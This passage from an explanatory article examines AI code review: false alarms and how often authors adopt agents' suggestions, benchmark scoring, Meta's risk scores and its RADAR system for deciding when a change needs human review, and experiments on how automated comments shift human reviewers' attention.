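These percentages probably overstate the problem for current review agents. The models are old, could not run code, and had to give a verdict on every function, whereas a review agent can leave code alone when it has nothing to report. Some of the requirements may also have been ambiguous. The effect of asking for explanations and fixes is harder to dismiss, because review tools ask for both in almost every comment. Jin and Chen reduced wrong rejections by running each rejected function and the model's proposed fix on a set of tests, then overturning rejections that the tests didn't support.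 On one set of exercises, the average rate of wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though some models then accepted slightly more faulty code.

More recent agents do better. Paina and colleagues had a panel of models try to reproduce a sample of the reported bugs, and about 85% turned out to be real. The rate was 89–95% for most agents but 64–73% for three. Zhang and colleagues examined 92 comments from four review tools and found 84% useful. If about one finding in six is mistaken, and an agent like Opus 5 writes six per review, an author can expect roughly one false alarm per change. This estimate is crude because it combines different tasks and models.

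Even one false alarm can waste the author's time, because finding out that a comment is mistaken often takes the same reading as checking a correct one. If the author is an AI agent, it may "correct" code that was fine. In the pipeline that Lopopolo describes, an agent keeps revising until the other agents have no more objections, so a change made to satisfy a mistaken objection could end up in the code.

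### Suggestions that authors turn down

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of how code authors respond to people and to AI agents. It covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When a comment contained replacement code that the author could accept directly, the researchers checked whether the merged code had moved closer to the suggestion. Authors adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people.

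The 83.4% of AI suggestions that were rejected were not all false alarms. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of them, and in another 16.4% it was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the issue. But in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in a different way, and in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it, although the researchers found no matching edit. So the agent had apparently found a real problem in about a third of the cases. Most AI comments get no reply, and there is no way to know why developers ignored those.

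The comparison with people is also uneven, because agents offered replacement code in 56.6% of the conversations they started and people in only 20.8%. People probably write out the exact code when the correction is small and they are sure of it, such as using the new name of a class. Suggestions that passed on this kind of project knowledge were adopted most often, at 75.8%. But the adoption gap was nearly as wide for suggestions about defects, where authors adopted 53.7% of those from people and 16.7% of those from agents, so people's choice of easy corrections is unlikely to explain all of it.

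Tantithamthavorn and colleagues followed RovoDev for a year across more than 1,900 Atlassian repositories. Code changed in response to 38.70% of RovoDev's comments, compared with 44.45% of human comments. This measure is more lenient than adoption because any edit made in response counts, but the contrast with the open-source projects is still large.

One reason may be that RovoDev discards many of its own comments before anyone sees them. A second language model checks whether each comment fits the change. Then a smaller model, which Atlassian trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments, predicts whether the author will act on it. This should remove a lot of noise, but it also selects for the outcome that the company measures, and it could discard correct comments of a kind that authors tend to ignore. If Atlassian's engineers habitually ignored warnings about rare failures, the filter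 would learn to remove those warnings.

All of these comments predate most of the models in CRBugBench. Zhong and colleagues' data ends in November 2025, and RovoDev used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already old by then. Newer agents may well have a higher adoption rate, but nobody has repeated the comparison on this scale.

### When human comments are the answer key

Some benchmarks score an agent by how well its review matches what human reviewers wrote about the same change, which can make agents seem much worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues built one of the more careful examples, c-CRAB. They collected review comments from open-source projects, kept those that described a specific problem, and turned each into a small test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. They ended up with 234 tests for 184 changes. To score a review tool, they give its comments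 to a coding agent, let the agent revise the change, and run the tests.

Four tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, and together they passed only 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100%, but only because the tests are based on their comments, so a tool's score doesn't change if it reports a serious bug that the human reviewer overlooked. Zhang and colleagues found 84% of these same tools' comments useful, even though the tools failed most of the tests.

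A tool can also find the right problem and still fail the test. In one change to PostHog, a product for analysing how people use websites, the new code stored text in a field with a limit of 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a type of field with no limit. Claude Code warned that long names might not fit and proposed raising the limit or adding a note to the documentation. It failed because the test looked for the unlimited type. Zhang and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the human's solution was better. They are right that it was better, but a programmer who read either comment would have known about the problem. About 82% of the tests, like this one, inspect the text or structure of the code without running it.

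The search for bugs across whole projects shows the same effect. Fewer than 9% of the agents' findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed, but most of the rest were real bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect search would score only 26–47% on this measure, because maintainers have not yet fixed many of the bugs they eventually will. They also estimate that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs that agents reported would still be unfixed in ten years. So agents may score low partly because they report real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing, which is a fair criticism but doesn't make the reports false.

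GitHub's own benchmark takes its correct answers from several sources (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026, *ReviewBench*). CRBugBench deals with the problem by keeping only bugs that somebody confirmed and fixed, including those that the original reviewers missed. Its recall figures are therefore easier to interpret than c-CRAB's, but they still cover only bugs that a person eventually noticed. An agent gets no credit for finding a bug that nobody has reported and no penalty for missing it, so recall over all the bugs in the code could be higher or lower than 71.9%.

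## How a pipeline decides which changes a person must review

Automated reviewers and people both miss many defects, so having both read every change would be safest, but few teams still have enough people for that. The other teams need a way to pick which changes can merge without human review before anyone knows which ones contain defects.

### Who or what may approve a merge

A GitHub project can require a certain number of approvals before a change merges, but not all of them have to come from people. GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts automatically, could submit approvals that counted toward that number. GitHub (2022) added a setting that lets administrators block these approvals. Without it, a developer could use a script to meet the requirement and merge a change that no colleague had seen. GitHub kept the approvals allowed by default to avoid breaking projects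 that relied on them.

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but this doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. An actual approval from Copilot does count, but only where an administrator has switched Copilot approvals on. On a project that requires one approval, a change can then merge without any person except its author having read it. If the author edits the change after Copilot approves it, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a colleague's, and the author has to request a new one.

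Besides limiting which files Copilot may approve, administrators can require human reviewers for particular files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of a project where the data platform team must review every change to a database script, and changes to login code need two reviews from the security team. A separate file called CODEOWNERS lists who looks after each part of the code, and GitHub can ask those people for a review even when the project doesn't require one.

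Path rules are easy to understand, but they don't depend on what a change does. If the online shop required a person to review every change in its payments folder, a colleague would have to approve even a spelling correction. The faulty invoice change is in a different folder, so Copilot could approve it alone.

### File paths compared with risk scores

Meta once relied on path rules during *code freezes*. It restricts changes in these periods, such as holidays, because a failure would affect many users and few engineers are around to fix it. Managers asked an expert in each area to list the paths where a change was most likely to cause an incident. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) checked these lists against the company's incident records. They then built two statistical models, one to estimate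 the risk of editing each file and one to estimate the risk of each change, and set both to flag as many changes as the experts' lists had.

| How Meta picks the changes to flag | Changes flagged | Incidents caught | Incident rate of flagged changes, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths chosen by experts | 27.3% | 38% | 1.6 times as high |
| Model of each file's risk | 27.3% | 56% | 3.4 times as high |
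| Model of each change's risk | 27.3% | 60.8% | 4.1 times as high |

The last column follows from the two before it. Flagging 27.3% of changes at random would catch about 27.3% of the incidents, so the experts did only slightly better than chance.

The strongest predictor in the change model, by far, was whether an earlier change to one of the same files had caused an incident. Whether the code belonged to a core service and how many lines were involved each improved the model's fit less than a fifth as much, and the number of files mattered even less. The author's earlier work on the files made no significant difference once the model included the other factors. A rule based only on size would therefore leave out most of what the model uses, and these results give little support to waiving review for a file's regular authors. However, experienced authors may take on the hardest changes,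 which would hide some of the benefit of their experience.

Other correlations in the data are misleading in the same way. Changes with more reviewers caused more incidents, presumably because teams assign more people to changes that already look dangerous. Mockus and colleagues point out that they could not deploy a model that seemed to imply developers could lower their risk by asking for fewer reviews.

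The file model did at least as well as the change model when flagging up to a fifth of changes. A small team without machine learning could probably get much of the benefit from a list of files that have caused problems before, although new files would have no history.

Path rules are still useful because these models estimate how likely an incident is, not how bad it would be. A change to login code may be unlikely to cause an incident and still be worth two reviews.

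### How Meta's Diff Risk Score works

Meta later replaced these models with the Diff Risk Score, which uses a version of its Llama language model. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) describe the training in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. They collected 855,282 past changes, 1,981 of which had caused an incident. The input for each change was its title, edited code and test plan, which lists the commands the author ran to check the change. They trained the model to output 1 if the change had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. For a new change, the risk score is the probability the model assigns to 1.

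Only 0.23% of the changes had caused an incident, so a model that predicted "no incident" every time would almost always have been right. To prevent this, the researchers removed harmless changes from the training data until there were five for every harmful one. Because of this, the score can't be read as the probability of an incident, but it can still rank changes from safest to riskiest, which is enough for triage.

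Abreu and colleagues tested the ranking on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. The riskiest 5% of changes accounted for 26.2% of the incidents, the riskiest 10% for 42.3%, and the riskiest half for 88.5%. The results were similar in a part of Meta whose changes the model had not been trained on.

Even so, a person who reads only flagged changes will find nearly all of them harmless. The riskiest 10% in this test came to about 18,100 changes, of which about 129, or one in 140, caused an incident.

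Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, has a similar model for the freezes it imposes during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that on data from 2024, 92.6% of the changes the model flagged were risky, and it flagged 78.8% of all risky changes. These figures are hard to compare with Meta's much weaker result because about 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents, roughly 30 times the rate in Meta's test, and flags are more often right when risky changes are common. The paper suggests that the model could shorten freezes "without compromising safety", which is hard to reconcile with about a fifth of the risky changes going out unflagged. Prime Video had not yet tried the model during a live event.

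According to Meta, the Diff Risk Score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes during one sensitive period in 2024 that a freeze would have blocked. The company now also uses the score to choose reviewers and tests and, in RADAR, to decide whether a change needs a human reviewer.

### A change's route through RADAR

RADAR stands for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. A change has to pass every stage that applies to it, and if it fails one, a person reviews it. Adams and colleagues describe different requirements for different kinds of author.

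Some changes come from *codemods*, programs that make the same kind of edit throughout a codebase, such as replacing an outdated function. Others come from RACER, Meta's AI agent for routine maintenance, which follows *runbooks*, each a set of stored instructions for one type of task, such as deleting unused code. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revision.

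| Source of the change | Risk score must be among | Does a language model read each change? | Main conditions for the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod that follows fixed rules | No limit | No | Engineers approve the codemod in advance |
| Codemod that uses AI | The safest 20% | Yes | Engineers vet its configuration |
| RACER runbook on the trusted list | The safest 50% | Yes | Clean record over 60 days, daily cap |
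| Any other RACER runbook | The safest 20% | Yes | Clean record over 60 days, daily cap |
| Person | The safest 5% | Yes | Suitable role and a team on call for failures |

A trusted AI source gets a limit ten times as high as a person's, probably because a runbook makes the same narrow kind of edit again and again. Its past results are therefore a fair guide to its next change, whereas a person's next change could be almost anything.

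To qualify, a runbook must have merged a minimum number of changes and caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its changes. The minimum affects how much a clean record means. A runbook that makes ten changes a day, the lowest cap, makes 600 in 60 days. At the average incident rate in Abreu and colleagues' test, it would have about a 36% chance of causing no incidents in that time. For a runbook that makes 2,000 changes a day, the highest cap, a clean record would be strong evidence of a below-average incident rate.

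Meta also keeps a list of runbooks that may never merge changes without human review, because they have caused incidents or touch sensitive code. It blocks any runbook with certain words in its name, including "test", so that no agent alters the company's testing systems unsupervised. The filter is crude, since a runbook can change tests without having "test" in its name.

A person must always review changes to open-source code and to code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, no matter who wrote them. For changes written by people, RADAR also rejects unfinished work, anything a reviewer has already turned down, and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. The automatic builds and tests must be in an acceptable state.

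A language model then reads the code and sorts each edit into a category. The safe categories include deleting unused code, reformatting, extra logging and better error handling. Signs of risk include bugs, security holes, major restructuring and code that would take a lot of effort to review. The model approves a change only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with a confidence of 8 turn out to be faulty, so an 8 shouldn't be read as an 80% chance of being right.

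An approved change from an AI source merges after a delay, during which anyone can reject it. The delay only helps if somebody looks at the change before it merges. A person whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter conditions, it needs no human review. The author can always wait for a reviewer instead.

The shop's invoice change shows how a defect might get through. If the shop treated invoicing as part of its company accounts, the change would go to a person whatever its score. Otherwise, little about it looks risky, because a loop that retries failed emails resembles better error handling, which is one of the safe categories. The language model would have to open `mail.py` to learn that the loop never makes a second attempt. The strict limit for human authors may be the best protection, since a change that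 alters how the software behaves might well fall outside the safest 5%.

Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits, and one organisation relies on the risk score much less. Adams and colleagues write in one place that its limit for trusted runbooks is the safest 50%, but elsewhere that its setting for AI-written changes is so loose that it effectively bypasses the score. If so, the decision about whether a person must review those changes would depend mostly on the language model's judgement.

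### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the paper and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. Compared with all other changes at Meta, those it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate. Both differences are much too large to be chance. But RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so those changes should have lower rates even if its reviews make no difference.

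Adams and colleagues give an example target for the risk score, which is to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company merges 100,000 changes and 170 of them cause incidents, about the rate in Abreu and colleagues' test.

| | Changes | Changes that cause incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 102 | 1.02% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 68 | 0.076% |

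Flagged changes cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of unflagged ones: (0.6 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.9) = 13.5. Sorting alone produces this gap, before any automated reviewer examines the changes. If the company let a program approve all 90,000 unflagged changes without examining them, it could still report a far lower incident rate for them than for flagged changes, unless human reviewers had been preventing many incidents among them. Unflagged changes still cause 68 of the 170 incidents, or 40%.

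RADAR is more selective than this example, because it accepts at most the safest half of most kinds of change and then applies its other filters. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the safest half had about 1/8 the incident rate of the riskier half. That is much smaller than a fiftyfold difference, so the exclusions, the language model or the routine nature of the work must account for the rest, unless the score has improved a lot since. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each contributes. Incidents fell much further than reverts did, which is consistent with selection, since the score predicts incidents and not reverts.

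Adams and colleagues give no absolute rates, so it isn't clear how many incidents the comparison involves. If other changes at Meta caused incidents at the rate in Abreu and colleagues' test, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents among the 535,290 changes. The rates also seem to cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't merge. If the unmerged changes led to hardly any reverts or incidents, the rates for merged changes would be about 1.6 times higher. Those would still be good results, at roughly half the usual revert rate and one thirtieth of the usual incident rate.

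The evidence for loosening the limit is weaker. Meta raised it from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more changes through without making them less safe. They report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes afterwards, but not how many it approved before. Their only safety figures are the same two ratios for all 535,290 changes, which combine the periods before and after the limit was raised. With so few incidents, even separate figures might not have revealed a doubling of the rate. The score also ranks the newly eligible changes as riskier than those that already qualified.

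A footnote gives better evidence that skipping human review did little harm. Experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the wording is ambiguous. It's also hard to know after the fact what a reviewer would have noticed, and the footnote leaves out smaller faults that people revert or quietly fix. Meta could test the effect directly by having people review a random sample of the changes that RADAR clears.

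RADAR seems to save time. Adams and colleagues report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from submitting a change to closing it, which can't be right as written because no time can fall by more than 100%. The reduction is about 77% if they mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, or about 70% if they mean 3.3 times as long. The median time that changes spent waiting for review and being reviewed was 35% lower. Some of this difference, too, could be because RADAR handles simpler changes.

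### When a human review is worth its cost

A human review pays for itself when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × q × C > cost of the review

Here p is the chance that the change still contains a harmful defect after the automated checks, q is the chance that the reviewer finds it, and C is the harm the defect would do if merged. The table gives three invented examples, each assuming that a review costs $50 of an engineer's time.

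| Change | p | C | Expected harm without review | Harm prevented if q is 50% | Harm prevented if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a log message | 0.1% | $500 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.10 |
| Retry failed invoices | 3% | $5,000 | $150 | $75 | $30 |
| Change how the shop charges cards | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $200 |

The log message change is never worth reviewing, and the card payments change always is. The invoice change is worth reviewing if the reviewer has a 50% chance of finding the defect, but not if the chance is 20%. The break-even chance is one in three, because the review costs $50 and $150 is at stake.

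Both values of q are plausible, though neither is a direct measurement. The 50% is the share of planted issues that developers found in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. The 20% comes from *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026), an audit of about 500 changes that one team had merged in the previous six weeks. Cate had AI agents turn reviewers' past comments into a list of checks and then look for changes that failed them. Individual reviewers had raised between 0% and 38% of the problems in the changes they read, with a median of around 20%. Since 92% of the changes had exactly one human reviewer, nobody else was likely to find what that person missed.

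The same audit gives a reason not to count every missed problem as harmful. Cate's agents traced 345 of the problems that nobody had raised and found that a later fix touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected by chance. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most and counted only fixes, so it would miss problems that merely make code hard to work with. But if most missed problems do no harm, a team that counts them all will overestimate p and require reviews it doesn't need.

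A fall in q makes a review less valuable, but it doesn't make the change safer. The invoice change carries $150 of expected harm whether its reviewer is careful or not. A team that followed the formula mechanically would respond to careless reviewing by cancelling the reviews, when it might do better to find a reviewer who knows `mail.py` or write a more realistic test. Even where review is still worthwhile, as with the card payments, the expected harm that gets past the reviewer rises from $500 to $800. Which changes to send to reviewers therefore depends partly on whether they become less careful as they approve more AI-written code.

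The value of q also depends on what the automated reviewer has already caught. If it mostly catches bugs that people find easily, the remaining bugs will be harder to find, and a person will be less likely to find them than their usual recall suggests.

Another difficulty with using a risk score in this formula is that Abreu and colleagues trained theirs on changes that had normally gone through human review, so it predicts which defects reviewers will miss. That is closer to p × (1 − q) than to p × q. Suppose 2% of a company's database changes contain a serious defect and reviewers catch 95% of these, while 0.4% of its page layout changes contain one and reviewers catch half. Database changes then cause incidents 0.1% of the time and layout changes 0.2%, so a score trained on those records would rank the database changes as safer. But without human review, the incident rate would rise to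 2% for database changes and only 0.4% for layout changes.

A low score can mean that a change is harmless or that people are good at reviewing it. RADAR's low incident rate suggests that this ambiguity has not caused serious trouble so far, and its exclusions probably help. It could cause more trouble as companies loosen their limits and more ordinary work skips human review.

The formula also leaves out what people learn from reading each other's code. A team that cares about this learning could subtract its value from the cost of the review, which would make a few more reviews worthwhile.

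### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

Meta also uses the score to assign extra reviewers to some changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial on the riskiest 5% of changes. Over five weeks, 7,981 changes went through normal review and 7,813 had an extra reviewer. A program picked that reviewer based on familiarity with the code and its author. If the author tried to merge a change from the second group without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer, a warning appeared. The author could dismiss it by giving a reason, or resolve it with a plan for undoing the change safely.

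With the extra reviewer, the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher in relative terms. For example, if 20% of changes fell below the threshold under normal review, about 22% would with the extra reviewer. Authors also abandoned 13.09% more changes, and reviewers wrote 6.18% more comments. The time from submission to merge rose by only 0.45%.

Because the trial was randomised, the new process almost certainly caused these differences, which is more than RADAR's figures can establish. But a lower risk score doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk, since the score is a model's output and not an observed incident, as Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge. Authors also had a reason to lower the score, because doing so cleared the warning. The model uses the test plan and title as well as the code, so an author might lower the score by describing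 their tests more fully without making the code any safer.

Counting incidents would have been more convincing, but the trial was probably too small for that. At the rate Abreu and colleagues found among the riskiest 5%, each group would have had about 70 incidents, and random variation could easily have hidden a reduction of a fifth.

It's also unclear how much extra reading took place. Active review time per change rose by only 0.97%, which is little for a process that adds a person. Some of the effect may have come from the warning, or from authors taking more care once they knew their change looked dangerous.

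Engineers complained that the program often recommended the wrong reviewer, so Paraspatki and colleagues built a new one that gives more weight to recent, substantial work with the code and its author. They compared the two programs on another 5,372 changes, all from the riskiest 2.5%. With the new program, reviewers spent 10.79% more time on each change, and the recommended person commented more often. The share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold did not differ detectably between the two programs. Either the extra time led to few important corrections, or it led to corrections that the risk score can't measure.

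## How an automated review changes the way a person reviews

The formula in the previous section depends on q, the chance that a reviewer finds a defect. The 50% used there comes from developers who started with only the code. In a shared pipeline, human reviewers often see the automated reviewer's comments or approval before they read the code, which could raise or lower q.

### Attention, acceptance and reduced search

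Suppose the automated reviewer leaves two comments on the shop's invoice change. One correctly points out that the log message doesn't identify which invoice failed. The other wrongly claims that `range(3)` makes four attempts. Neither mentions the real defect, which is that the loop ignores the `False` that `mail.send` returns when it fails.

A colleague who reads these comments will probably look hardest at the two lines they refer to. The colleague might also believe the false comment and ask the author to write `range(2)`, which would add a second defect. They might take the lack of a comment on `mail.send` as a sign that the line is fine, and never open `mail.py`.

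Extra attention to the lines an automated reviewer marks does no harm if the human reviewer still reads the rest as carefully as before. People can accept a false comment only where the automated reviewer has made one, but if they search less themselves, they can miss problems anywhere in the change. They would presumably search least when the automated reviewer reports no problems.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who work with automated aids. When an aid is imperfect, people make errors of commission, following its wrong advice, and errors of omission, overlooking a problem because the aid didn't report it. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Many code reviewers are in this position because they review between stretches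 of writing their own code. Experts become complacent too, and simple practice doesn't eliminate the problem.

### Evidence from mammograms

Some of the closest evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where programs have marked suspicious areas on X-ray images for more than twenty years. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 film readers, who examine these images for signs of cancer, 60 cases with a program's output. Half the cases contained a cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the program was wrong about half of these cancers. Another 19 readers examined the same cases without the program.

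The readers who had the program found a smaller share of the cancers than those who worked without it. The gap was widest for cancers that the program had failed to mark. The researchers deliberately picked cases on which the program did badly, so the result doesn't show that such programs do harm overall. They ran the study without the program afterwards, to explain the unexpected result of the first study, so differences between the two groups of readers could account for part of the gap.

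A wrong mark can affect both where people look and what they conclude. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people prioritize the marked area and search the others less. In one of its experiments, people were also more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the program's mark was wrong. The equivalent in code review would be a human reviewer who reads `return False` in `mail.py` and decides it can't matter because the automated reviewer didn't flag it.

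Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested something closer to a machine-cleared change. Their program displayed a message beside the image without marking the image itself. In two experiments, the message appeared only when the program detected a possible cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, and those the program classified as clear were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The 152 participants, who had no medical expertise, each judged 300 images. Thirty of the images contained a cancer, and the program failed to flag 10 of those.

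People missed more cancers when every image had a message. The gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers was also wider, and people were less willing to report a cancer on images the program had marked clear. An explicit all-clear may reduce scrutiny more than no message does. If this carries over to code, it matters for tools such as Copilot that give a verdict on every change.

However, Patterson and Kunar had no group that worked without the program. Their results show that people missed more with one kind of message than with the other, but not whether people with either kind did worse than they would have alone.

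The participants also had good reason to become less suspicious of unflagged images. Of the 190 images that the program didn't flag, 10 (5.3%) contained a cancer, compared with 10% of all the images. Similarly, a code change that an automated reviewer doesn't flag is less likely to be defective than an average one and deserves somewhat less reading time. But people may cut back by more than the program's accuracy justifies. Patterson and Kunar didn't tell participants how accurate the program was, and few code reviewers know how accurate their own tools are.

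### Why defects become rarer

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Patterson and Kunar cite many laboratory experiments that found this, and one experiment in a clinic that found it among specialists reading mammograms. One explanation is that when people seldom find anything, they stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. Rarity can't explain Alberdi and colleagues' result, because half of their cases contained a cancer, so rarity is probably an additional problem.

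When authors fix what an automated reviewer finds before a colleague reads the change, the colleague sees fewer defects. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 changes contain one serious defect each. If the automated reviewer catches 72% of these, about the best score on CRBugBench, and the authors fix them all, 28 defective changes are left. The colleague now sees a defective change in about one of every 36 reviews instead of one of every ten. At five reviews a day, that is one every seven working days instead of one every two.

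Triage has the opposite effect, because it removes safe changes from the colleague's queue. In the test of Meta's risk score, about one in 140 of the riskiest tenth of changes caused an incident, compared with one in 590 of all changes. That is four times as many, but still far fewer than the one in ten that the mammogram participants faced. (Incidents are also much rarer than defects, so a reviewer at Meta would find something wrong more often than this.)

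It's unclear how much of the rarity effect applies to code. Looking for a shape in an image takes seconds, whereas a code reviewer has to work out what the code does. Most code reviews also turn up something to comment on, even if it is only a misleading name. Finding these small problems could keep reviewers engaged, but it could also leave them satisfied with a review that missed the defect.

### Seventy-two reviews with and without GPT-4

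In the main experiment on code, by Tufano and colleagues, 29 developers looked for planted issues. The developers wrote 24 reviews from scratch and started another 48 from a supplied review. GPT-4 had written the supplied review for half of these. For the other half, the researchers wrote comments naming every planted issue, had GPT-4 rephrase them, and told the developers that the review was automatic. The developers could delete, reword or add comments before submitting their own version.

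| | No supplied review | GPT-4's review | Review naming every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time in minutes (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
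| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of GPT-4's findings on average. The averages in the table give 81%, perhaps because the 89% is the average of the individual reviews' percentages. Either way, developers believed most of the findings. But Tufano and colleagues don't report how many findings were false, so neither figure shows how often people accept wrong ones.

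GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average, but when developers started from them, their final reviews contained no more of these issues than reviews written from scratch. If the developers had found half of the remaining 58% themselves, they would have reached about 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reviews biased the developers, who concentrated on the places it had marked and barely looked for other issues.

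Part of their evidence for this is where the comments were. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments together covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for reviews written from scratch, although a typical review covered about as many lines in both conditions. In the number conversion program, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places that nobody else commented on, while three developers with GPT-4's help raised only three such issues.

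Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody searched less. Three people who keep the same nine comments will comment on the same lines, however carefully they read everything else. The 71% also depends on the assumption that the issues GPT-4 missed were unrelated to the ones the developers missed. If GPT-4 mostly found issues that people find anyway, diligent developers would still have finished near 50%.

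Developers who started from a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else added an average of 5.6 issues of their own. Those who worked from scratch reported 7.7 issues, of which about two would have been planted (half of an average of four), leaving 5.7. So both groups seem to have found about the same number of other problems. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with averages, and most of these other problems were less serious than the planted ones. Still, it suggests that a machine's review doesn't make people stop looking elsewhere.

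The finding about severity is also uncertain. Two outside developers rated the issues from 1 to 3, and the planted ones averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other issues that GPT-4 raised. Developers who started from GPT-4's review therefore reported more minor issues but no more of the serious ones. But with only 24 reviews in each condition, the standard error in the paper's regression implies that GPT-4's help could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. For a developer with a 50% chance of finding one, that could mean anywhere from about 33% to 66%.

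The developers saved no time, even when the review they were given was entirely correct. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments when they had the complete list, and 12 minutes when they wrote all the comments themselves. Tufano and colleagues think this is because people had to understand each supplied comment and check it against the code. The differences in total time were not statistically significant.

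### What better automated reviewers might change

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how good automated findings are today. Its evidence about people may have aged better, but the same behaviour could now have different results. A reviewer who only passes on what the program found will report 42% of the issues if the program finds 42%, which is worse than reviewing alone. If the program finds 70%, that reviewer would do better than the developers who worked from scratch, but would still catch none of the remaining 30%.

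In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited this experiment as the controlled evidence on how automated reviews redirect attention. Two other experiments suggest that the effect of existing comments depends on the circumstances.

In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini and colleagues, 2020), 85 people, 57 of them practitioners, each reviewed one change. Some could see a comment supposedly left by an earlier reviewer. According to Tufano and colleagues, such comments helped people find specific types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Spadini and colleagues saw no drop in how well people found other types, so drawing attention to one problem doesn't have to make reviewers miss others. But a single comment from a colleague is quite different from a list of nine findings that looks complete.

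In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it had trained to criticise code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer problems that didn't exist. The people seem to have contributed mainly by removing false findings. This is encouraging, because they could have accepted the model's wrong comments, but it also suggests that they found few bugs the model had missed.

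*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool at Meta that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a patch, a small edit that carries out the request. In a randomised trial in October and November 2024, reviewers who could see these patches took longer over their reviews. Engineers said they felt responsible for checking each patch before accepting it. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the patches only to the code's authors and collapsed them for reviewers. Yang and colleagues also cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which changes took longer to close on average after the company introduced automated review.

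These reviewers did not accept the machine's output blindly, but that output was a patch, which they could inspect and felt obliged to. When an automated reviewer reports no problems, there is nothing comparable to inspect, so the only way to check is to review the whole change.

### When people are warier of AI

Some people become more careful when they know AI was involved. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, asking the same questions about changes written by people and by AI. About 65% said they start with less trust in AI-written changes. If they still had doubts, 19.4% said they would block approval of a human-written change, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written one. For AI-written changes, respondents also relied less on test coverage and more on thinking through the critical cases themselves.

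Reviewers may not review code the way they say they do. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some passages were labeled as AI-generated, but people had written all of the code. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

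Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for very simple passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. The distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. Shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly, although many said they had.

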